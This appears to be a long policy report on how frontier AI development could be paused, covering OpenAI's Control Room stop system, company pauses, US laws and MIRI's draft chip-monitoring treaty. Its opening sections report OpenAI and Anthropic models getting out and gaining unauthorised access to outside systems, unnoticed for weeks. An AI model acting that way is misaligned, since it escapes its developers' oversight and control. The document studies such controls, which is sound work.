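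The pause that followed lasted until October 1 and was broader than the earlier one. It covered training, evaluations and the use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume only after checking its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It also said it would start a fresh run with better alignment training instead of continuing with the model that had got out. During the pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

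OpenAI's new stopping system, Control Room, is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after a decision to stop a job. The software that runs the models checks whether a job still has permission to run one and stores the answer for a short time. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to this storage. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room breaks down, model output also stops.

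This is a serious piece of engineering and a small working version of what the critics want governments to have. Its permission checks resemble the ones Mark Nitzberg suggested for AI chips, but here the authority is OpenAI. The 35 seconds start only when someone there decides to stop, and in September the alert and its acknowledgement alone took up to 18 minutes. A faster switch would also have done little in July, when nobody at OpenAI realised for weeks there was something to switch off.

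Anthropic at first argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary while its safeguards held. It made this argument shortly before OpenAI announced its August measures, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By then, Anthropic's own models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, though the incidents were less severe than OpenAI's. How a company responds to an incident still depends largely on the judgement of the people running it.

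In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research further capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This suggests that one company gains little by delaying one run, at least while its smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue.

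In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories, Siddiqui reports. Even if the companies all wanted to stop, they might need a government's help to agree on it, because competition law restricts agreements between companies to hold back their products. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

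### What governments can compel

The two best-known American laws on frontier AI are mainly about disclosure, and neither gives an official the power to halt a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

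SB 53 could give a company's firm written promise to stop some legal force, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a promise that depends on competitors would be hard to enforce, because the attorney general might have to show what the company knew about other laboratories. The fine is also small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. On the figures Scher and colleagues give, $1 million is roughly the 2025 price of 32 H100s.

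The companies also keep separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic's policy says that the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI does something similar for the European Union's AI Act. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond current legal requirements. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a promise to pause that appears only in a voluntary policy.

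State officials have a more unusual form of leverage over OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the restructuring, thinks the most important is a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. A director who kept a dangerous run going to please investors would break this commitment, but one who sincerely believed that humanity needed OpenAI to stay ahead probably would not. The concession also applies only to OpenAI.

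The main federal result of the autumn's alarm is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, the day AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Amodei says it advocates, across the industry, something close to his proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside an AI company with employee-like access. The Accord has no penalties for companies that ignore it.

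Embedded evaluators are the first of three steps in Amodei's September plan, and Anthropic has begun working with them. They are meant to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The next steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, though not strictly in that order. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behavior. Without such a regulator, an evaluator can only warn the company, and perhaps the public, that a training run is dangerous. That warning could matter a great deal if the company's leaders care about their reputation, but very little if they think they are about to win a race.

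Anthropic has also been circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

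Such a test would be hard to meet in time. Critics think the best time to stop a dangerous system is before it exists, when a court has only test results and forecasts to go on. By the time a catastrophe is imminent in the ordinary sense, the model may have been running for months. A demanding standard protects companies from officials who panic or abuse their power, but it would also make a fallback slow to use. The fallback could still work against a model that had already done something alarming.

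Amodei's November outline goes further, with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, compared with Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days.

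The compulsory wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successor. Amodei believes this has been speeding up AI progress since about the summer. If each new model immediately helps to make a better one, developers may have little time to examine any of them. The wait gives people time to test a model before it influences the next. Developers can still train the next model in the meantime with older tools, and Amodei doesn't want to prevent that, because he regards a general pause as infeasible.

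Of all these measures, the power to block training could most clearly stop a run against the developer's wishes. The AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passed it, could do something similar for a dangerous system that already exists. Both would bind companies under American law, including any that refused to slow down voluntarily, so they would be a large improvement on a company's promise. But neither would reach a laboratory in China. Amodei praises the White House for arranging a hotline with China to report incidents, but a hotline gives neither country a way to stop the other. Apart from his support for export controls, his plan covers what developers do with their models and does not address who has the chips.

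### How good the brakes are

The developers' best evidence that a company can stop despite competition is what they have already given up. OpenAI stopped its most capable training even though rivals could have used the days to catch up, and it discarded a run instead of repairing it. It estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Anthropic has delayed a training run without an incident prompting it to. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

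A company can also act far faster than a government. OpenAI can cut off a job in under a minute, while an order under Anthropic's bill would have to go through a court. Company staff know their own systems and can stop one suspicious run without interrupting medical research or anyone else's work. A company's own shutdown controls are probably better than anything an international body could offer for an accident inside a single laboratory.

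OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the laboratories, along with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. OpenAI does not claim that voluntary restraint is enough. The leading developers and their critics now agree on more than they did in 2023. Both think that a company acting alone is in a weak position and that governments should be involved.

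The critics answer that these brakes have worked only in easy conditions. The companies chose to pause in 2026, and the pauses lasted weeks, while Lifland thinks the work needs many years. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, though Anthropic has yet to start its postponed run. None of the pauses showed what a company would do if stopping meant permanently losing its place at the frontier, and Anthropic's policy includes no commitment for that case.

 

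The critics are right if enforcement means that someone can overrule a company that wants to continue. Today that power rests mostly with the company's own board. State officials can impose fines, and Congress could give federal officials the power to block a run in the United States. Control Room can cut off every research job at OpenAI, but nobody has an equivalent for chips that OpenAI doesn't operate.

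## How a halt would be enforced through chips

MIRI's most detailed design for controlling chips worldwide is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They took many of its mechanisms from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and they describe its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

The agreement would limit how many FLOP anyone may use to train a model and how many chips anyone may keep outside inspected sites, both of which governments can count. It would also restrict some research to limit algorithmic progress.

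### The coalition

The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, though the council could admit others. A technical body headed by a director-general would keep the lists of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In urgent cases, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

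The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The two governments would also check on each other with their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

These rules stop either country from overruling the other, but they create a problem with inspections. When there is credible evidence of a secret project, the council can call a challenge inspection, and the host country has 24 hours to open the site. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, gives countries no right to refuse, although no government has yet called a challenge inspection under it. A refusal would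 look very suspicious, so the veto might be worth little in practice, but the procedure would still be stronger without it.

### The limits on training

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

The upper limit is low by recent standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The draft would let people keep using these models but ban training new ones on that scale. Because many of the existing models' weights are public and governments cannot recall them, the draft also bans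 post-training (further training of existing models) above 10²³ FLOP.

A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to submit all its training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it started. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions, even above the upper limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

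Scher and colleagues limit training FLOP because engineers can estimate it in advance. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Algorithmic progress weakens any limit on FLOP, which is one reason they set theirs below the 2025 frontier.

### Why 16 chips

Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a declared site open to inspectors. Chips would be counted together if they were in the same building or linked by a fast connection. Three unconnected servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building.

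A short calculation explains the number. If a training run keeps sixteen H100s busy half the time, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they do

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate they need 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to reach 10²² FLOP, and a hundred times as long, or about four years, to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues get times half as long as these, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips use FP8, a less precise number format in which an H100 is about twice as fast. The agreement would count every FP8 operation in full, so their shorter times are the safer guide.

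The chip limit therefore enforces the ban on large runs by making them impractically slow. Inspectors don't have to know what every small group of chips is doing, because a forbidden run on 16 chips would take years, giving the authorities time to discover it. The limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips can pass in a week or two. At that level, the rules depend on people obeying the law. Scher and colleagues think this is probably acceptable, since models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. They add that the technical body might later have to lower the chip limit, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents.

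They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They say finding a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, but finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

### Finding the existing chips

The coalition would start with the largest groups of chips because they could complete a forbidden run soonest. The times in this table are based on the same assumptions as the calculation above, and the deadlines come from Scher and colleagues' suggested schedule.

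| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 minutes | about 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 33 minutes | about 2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 6 hours | about 3 weeks | Day 10 |
| 100 | about 2 days | about 8 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | about 2 weeks | about 4 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | about 8 months | about 63 years | None |

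Large sites are easier to detect than small ones because they use far more electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, similar to an average American home. A site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, and the transmission lines and substations that supply it are visible in satellite images. Sixteen draw only about 11 kilowatts, no more than a short street of houses. Satellite images and electricity records therefore help find large sites, and inspectors would visit places with unusually high consumption, such as aluminium smelters, to confirm what was inside.

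For smaller groups of chips, governments would rely more on paperwork and people. Owners would have to report their chips, and officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Officials could also interview the technicians who build and maintain data centres, protect whistleblowers and pay owners to hand over their chips. Scher and colleagues want governments to begin tracking groups of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect.

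The draft is inconsistent about how long this would take. Its main text gives countries 120 days to find, register and gather every group of chips above the limit, but an appendix schedule allows two years for the smallest groups. Two years seems much more realistic. Most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large facilities, so the coalition could account for most of the world's AI computing power long before it had found most of the sites.

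Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay in place, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller groups of chips would move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

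Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips are worth the effort of monitoring even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A few thousand forgotten H100s could still train a dangerous model even if millions of newer chips existed.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to its installation at a declared site. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to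 stop making AI chips.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, complicates this because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. China's growing chip industry would have to accept the same inspectors.

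Members of the coalition could trade AI chips with each other fairly freely, as long as the technical body tracked the sales. Countries outside the coalition would normally get none, which would give them a reason to join. Even between members, a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the whole council's consent, because a country could build factories, leave the agreement and go on making chips for years.

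### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that nobody is using them for forbidden training. The draft gives them several methods, including cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also ask the operator to declare what each chip has been doing, then rerun some of that work to see whether the results match.

One of the simplest methods is for inspectors to allow only slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips training a model together have to exchange much more data than chips answering users' questions, so a site with slow connections can keep running existing models but can't practically train a large new one. Inspectors can enforce this without reading any private data.

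If no method gives enough assurance at a site, the chips there would have to be shut off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. This is crude and would sacrifice useful services, but it gives the coalition a fallback while better methods are in development.

Checking inference is harder than checking training. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so the coalition could mostly let people run them. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research when an agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to know what people were asking the models to do and whether anyone was training a new one.

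This would probably mean running automatic filters over users' requests and models' answers. AI companies already do this to catch misuse, and Scher thinks adding AI research to their list of forbidden uses would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the filters covered every relevant chip would be much harder. It would also be far more intrusive than limiting the connections between chips.

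### Restricting research

The draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, including the design of better AI chips and methods for training large models across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here.

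Counting chips would not enforce these rules. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the technical innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The agreement lets anyone keep twice that capacity unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

But researchers eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Scher therefore suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. Finding one would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research elsewhere, and inspectors could stop the developer from using it on the largest clusters. This seems to be one of the better ideas in the paper, since controlling chips would then limit the value of even undetected research.

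The rest depends mostly on watching people. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Whistleblowers could receive money and, if necessary, asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

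Making the research illegal might do more than any inspection. Most researchers want a legal job and few investors would fund illegal work, so Scher guesses that the effort spent on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its former level. He calls this figure speculative.

Governments could use some of Scher's 28 methods immediately, with no new technology. These include whistleblower channels, interviews, intelligence work, and signed statements from several employees that their organisation is obeying the rules. Having AI check a company's code is more promising for routine monitoring, because it could report a violation without showing the company's secrets to a human inspector. But inspectors would need to know that the check had run every time and that nobody could trick the AI. Methods for proving which data a developer trained a model on also need more research.

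Automating research would change which of these methods matter. An AI system can't become a whistleblower the way an uneasy employee can, and anyone with the weights can copy it. But governments can monitor AI systems closely without violating the systems' civil liberties, at least as most people see it now. Scher argues that most AI research today needs both experts and compute, and that once AI is good enough at research, the research will need only compute. Controlling chips would then matter even more, and small unmonitored groups of chips would be more dangerous.

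Scher adds that the risk of governments abusing these powers varies a lot between methods. A confidential whistleblower hotline is fairly harmless, but software that records everything a researcher types could easily stay in use after it is no longer needed.

### Sanctions and force

Inspections only detect violations, so the agreement also needs a way to respond to them. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, order the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

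As a last resort, the draft allows what Scher and colleagues call protective actions. A member country with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. The country would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

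A country could act in this way without the council's approval, though the council would review the action afterwards. This partly makes up for the council's need for consensus, which would presumably let a member accused of cheating block any measure against itself. Ultimately, the United States and China would keep to the agreement because each feared what the other might do. A threat to act is more believable against a small country than against a nuclear power.

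A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers may not hold, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option in which the United States and China would each install a kill switch in the other's clusters that could permanently shut down the hardware. They left this option out of the draft because they preferred to keep deterrence to a minimum.

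### How much of the technology exists

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025), three of the draft's authors, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, had already rated the technology that a halt might need. A high rating meant that a measure faced no technological hurdles, and a medium rating meant that it would take significant effort to put into practice. A low rating meant that it lacked even a working prototype and that important parts of it remained undefined. They called the ratings preliminary.

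| Measure | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting and monitoring data centres | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as limits on connections between chips | High |
| Gathering chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Inspecting chip factories | Medium |
| Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
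| Location tracking built into chips | Low |
| Usage controls built into chips | Low |
| Monitoring through software | Low |

The ratings cover technology but not politics. Data-centre inspections rate high because people know how to enter a building and count chips, even though no American or Chinese official is allowed to do this in the other country. A highly rated measure also may not give inspectors all the information they need. Barnett and colleagues rate controls at the data centre as ready, but a year later Scher still listed chip-use verification among the methods that need significant research. The two judgements are compatible because cutting a connection between chips is much simpler than proving what the chips have been computing.

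The low rating for location tracking now looks out of date, at least for rough locations. In the usual method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because a signal can't travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is close, and several servers in different places can narrow down its location. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports demonstrations of this method on H100s. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, also says working prototypes exist.

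Nvidia seems to agree that chips can be tracked. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed American law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), Rep. Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

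The law is the Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored to stop chip smuggling to China. A draft that the House Rules Committee published in July 2025 listed acceptable ways to secure a chip, including on-site audits, certification by an American company and location checks by message. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the government up to a year to require such a mechanism on exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits are optional and only have to be "periodic". Nuclear inspectors arrive at random or at short notice, so that nobody has time to move anything. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound and applies equally to inspections under a halt.

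Congress may add the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on December 3, 2026 for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The Act would give governments useful practice at tracking chips, but it covers only chips outside the United States, and a worldwide halt would also have to cover American data centres.

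Location checks also don't show what a chip is being used for. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that they give only a rough position, accurate enough to tell whether a chip is still in the country that bought it. That would help enforce an export ban and could warn inspectors that somebody had moved chips abroad, but the inspectors would still have to find the building that held them.

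An American tracking system would not necessarily reassure China. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained backdoors. Nvidia strongly denies that they do. In a joint halt, both countries would need to be able to examine the system and trust that the other could not disable it or use it for spying.

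Controls that can detect what a chip is doing, and withstand a government's attempts to defeat them, would take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for good ones, with less secure versions possible within months. They think engineers could add them to existing chips in another year or two, provided governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, the draft relies on inspectors at the sites.

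### Whether inspectors could do the job now

Some people outside MIRI think governments could verify a slowdown without waiting for any of this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They could enter the offices and data centres and read internal messages, code and records of how the chips had been used. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors would look for undeclared chips by comparing manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips they could see.

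Sceptics say that governments would accept monitoring only if it protected their secrets, and that the technology for such monitoring is not yet robust. The commentary responds by proposing to give up most of the secrecy. It argues that states can already steal AI companies' secrets fairly easily, so openness would change less than it seems.

This is probably right about large training runs. A run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks would be very hard to hide from inspectors who can read the computing records and question the staff. Finer rules, such as a ban on letting AI do AI research by itself, would be harder to check. OpenAI had full access to its own records in 2026 and still took about seven weeks to understand what its agents were doing. The commentary suggests having AI read the records for the inspectors, but METR's investigators tried that after the July incident and found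 that their AI agents were often unreliable.

The argument about secrets is less convincing. A company that expects to lose some secrets to spies may still refuse to hand over all of them, and a military data centre would be even less willing. Scher and colleagues allow for this by giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relying more on automated checks there, but the technology for those checks is the least ready.

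## Other designs for stopping AI development

MIRI's draft agreement is the most detailed design for a halt, but several other groups have published their own. They disagree about what governments should control and who should control it. They also expect different things from alignment research, which affects how long they want the halt to last.

### Banning superintelligence by name

ControlAI's "A Narrow Path" (October 2024) aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It says that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans, so it proposes national laws first, then international institutions that can survive rivalry between governments, and only then the science of building powerful AI that stays under human control. Alignment-first plans try to do that science while development continues.

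The laws would work mainly through licences. In a policy brief, ControlAI proposes independent national regulators that would license developers whose models pass certain compute thresholds and benchmarks of general intelligence. The regulators would also forbid some capabilities, including autonomous self-improvement, unauthorised replication and "environmental breakout", in which a model escapes the computers its developer runs it on.

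A compute threshold is easy to check in advance, but it misses a small model that can improve itself. A ban on self-improvement covers that model, but only if somebody notices that it has this ability. A developer could break the breakout rule without knowing it, as OpenAI's slow response to its agents in 2026 showed. The plan also needs regulators who can resist pressure from their own governments, and they would be hard to find in China.

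By 2026 ControlAI was campaigning for a simpler design. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, by its chief executive Andrea Miotti (2026), calls for a worldwide ban and names no FLOP limit. A treaty he had earlier helped draft set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as MIRI's. Miotti would enforce the ban through the chip supply chain and satellite images of data centres. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He doesn't mention military strikes, which MIRI's draft allows as a last resort.

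Miotti argues that there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI much smarter than humans, because capabilities are improving far faster than the research into controlling them. He also argues that even if a brilliant scientist found a solution, nobody could stop a different company or country from rushing ahead without it. The second argument is stronger, since an optimist about alignment could accept it too. In an online comment, Miotti calls a globally enforced ban the precondition for any plan to build superintelligence safely. He adds that ControlAI has not decided whether anyone should eventually build it.

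ControlAI has also drafted a law for Britain. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the law as a first step toward an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, with large fines or prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, and the government has declined to support it, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a similar American effort.

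The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around human authorities. This definition describes the danger well, but like any limit on capability, it would be hard to apply before training. In practice, officials would mostly rely on the bill's other powers to monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence.

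### Where to set the compute limit

PauseAI, a campaign group with national branches in more than 15 countries, does give numbers. In its proposal of February 2025, PauseAI (2025) would allow developers to train a general AI system only if they could guarantee its safety. The rule would apply to any model that met one of three conditions:

- more than 10¹² parameters (another word for weights)
- more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training
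- an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of models.

The 86% test-score threshold is about what GPT-4 scored, and PauseAI (2024) had used GPT-4 as the standard in an earlier version. DeepSeek-V3 later beat that score with less than a third of the compute that PauseAI's limit allows. The threshold would therefore cover many models that the compute limit permits, and ever smaller ones as methods improve. A group that wants a pause may not mind this, but a regulator would have to guess a model's score before anyone had trained it.

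PauseAI wants the process for making the treaty to be "impervious to vetoes by any single country", while MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over almost everything. PauseAI's approach would stop one reluctant government from blocking the rest. But it probably could not bind the United States or China without that country's consent, and PauseAI calls both countries' involvement crucial.

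PauseAI warns that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train the systems that would need it. Two of its organisers, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the laboratories either underestimate how hard alignment is or are reckless about it. Their public demand in 2026 is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately backed by a binding treaty. They describe the pause as a tool and say they would support a better one if it appeared.

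Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives an example of a much higher training limit in an appendix to his essay "Keep the Future Human". It caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP and inference at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's limit and about 250 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit in about six hours, PauseAI's in a little over two days and Aguirre's in nearly eight months. Aguirre's example would stop only the largest runs and leave most existing AI unaffected, so it would be much less disruptive than MIRI's limit, but it would leave more room for algorithmic progress to produce something dangerous under the cap.

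The cap on inference is unusual. It is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed and, unlike a cap on training, limits how fast a finished AI system can run. This could matter a lot if developers use models to do AI research, because a developer that had stopped training could still run an existing model very fast to design a better one.

In Aguirre's example, the US government would begin alone by asking every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop new runs above the cap. It would press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, licensing would replace the request. Making the pause conditional limits what the United States could lose, but one determined holdout could end the arrangement.

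Aguirre (2025) would eventually put enforcement into the chips. He points out in *Chapter 8* of the essay that phones already use cryptography to make sure they run only approved software, and that AI chips could do something similar. A chip might connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It might also need a new licence after a certain amount of computation, so a regulator could turn a model off by withholding the next licence.

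Phone locks are an encouraging precedent for usage controls built into chips, but not a close one. A phone's owner usually wants the lock to work, and a thief has one phone and a small budget. A government breaking its own promise would have its best engineers and thousands of chips to practise on. In July 2025, MIRI's researchers rated usage controls built into chips as low in readiness.

Aguirre objects to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and superintelligence not only because research is unfinished. He also argues that such systems would absorb power instead of granting it, so a company or country that built one to gain an advantage would lose control to it. For powerful systems below the caps, he relies on institutions and on strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was not negligent. The liability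 would be heaviest for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harms they could survive, but it can't do much to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

Any fixed compute cap goes out of date as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a white paper on a "Compute Pause Button" co-written by PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, proposes updating the cap by running a broad set of capability tests on new models. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best, an expert panel would lower the cap. For instance, if a result that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP now took 10²⁴, the panel might cut the cap tenfold. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out which tests to use, and they recommend a large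 safety margin until testing improves.

Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their eleven mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI, so their paper organises the parts of MIRI's design more than it competes with it. Some mechanisms act on the hardware, some trace chips and their buyers, and some limit exports and production. For each one, they ask who makes the rule, who prevents violations and who checks afterwards. They compare this to income tax, where employers withhold money from wages and auditors look for mistakes later. They don't claim that the political will exists yet, or that all of the technology does.

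Their complaint is mostly about testing and regulation, not alignment research itself. They argue that current policy focuses on how people use and release AI and leaves the computing infrastructure for dangerous training largely unregulated. They also note that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of, which is a problem for any plan that trains a model first, then relies on testing to decide whether it is safe.

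### Closing the chip factories

Production quotas are one of the white paper's mechanisms, and a moratorium on new AI chips is a quota of zero. It is the crudest option and probably the easiest to check, because inspectors would only need to know whether a handful of factories were making the chips, not what any chip was computing. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the factories could keep running as long as inspectors could track their output.

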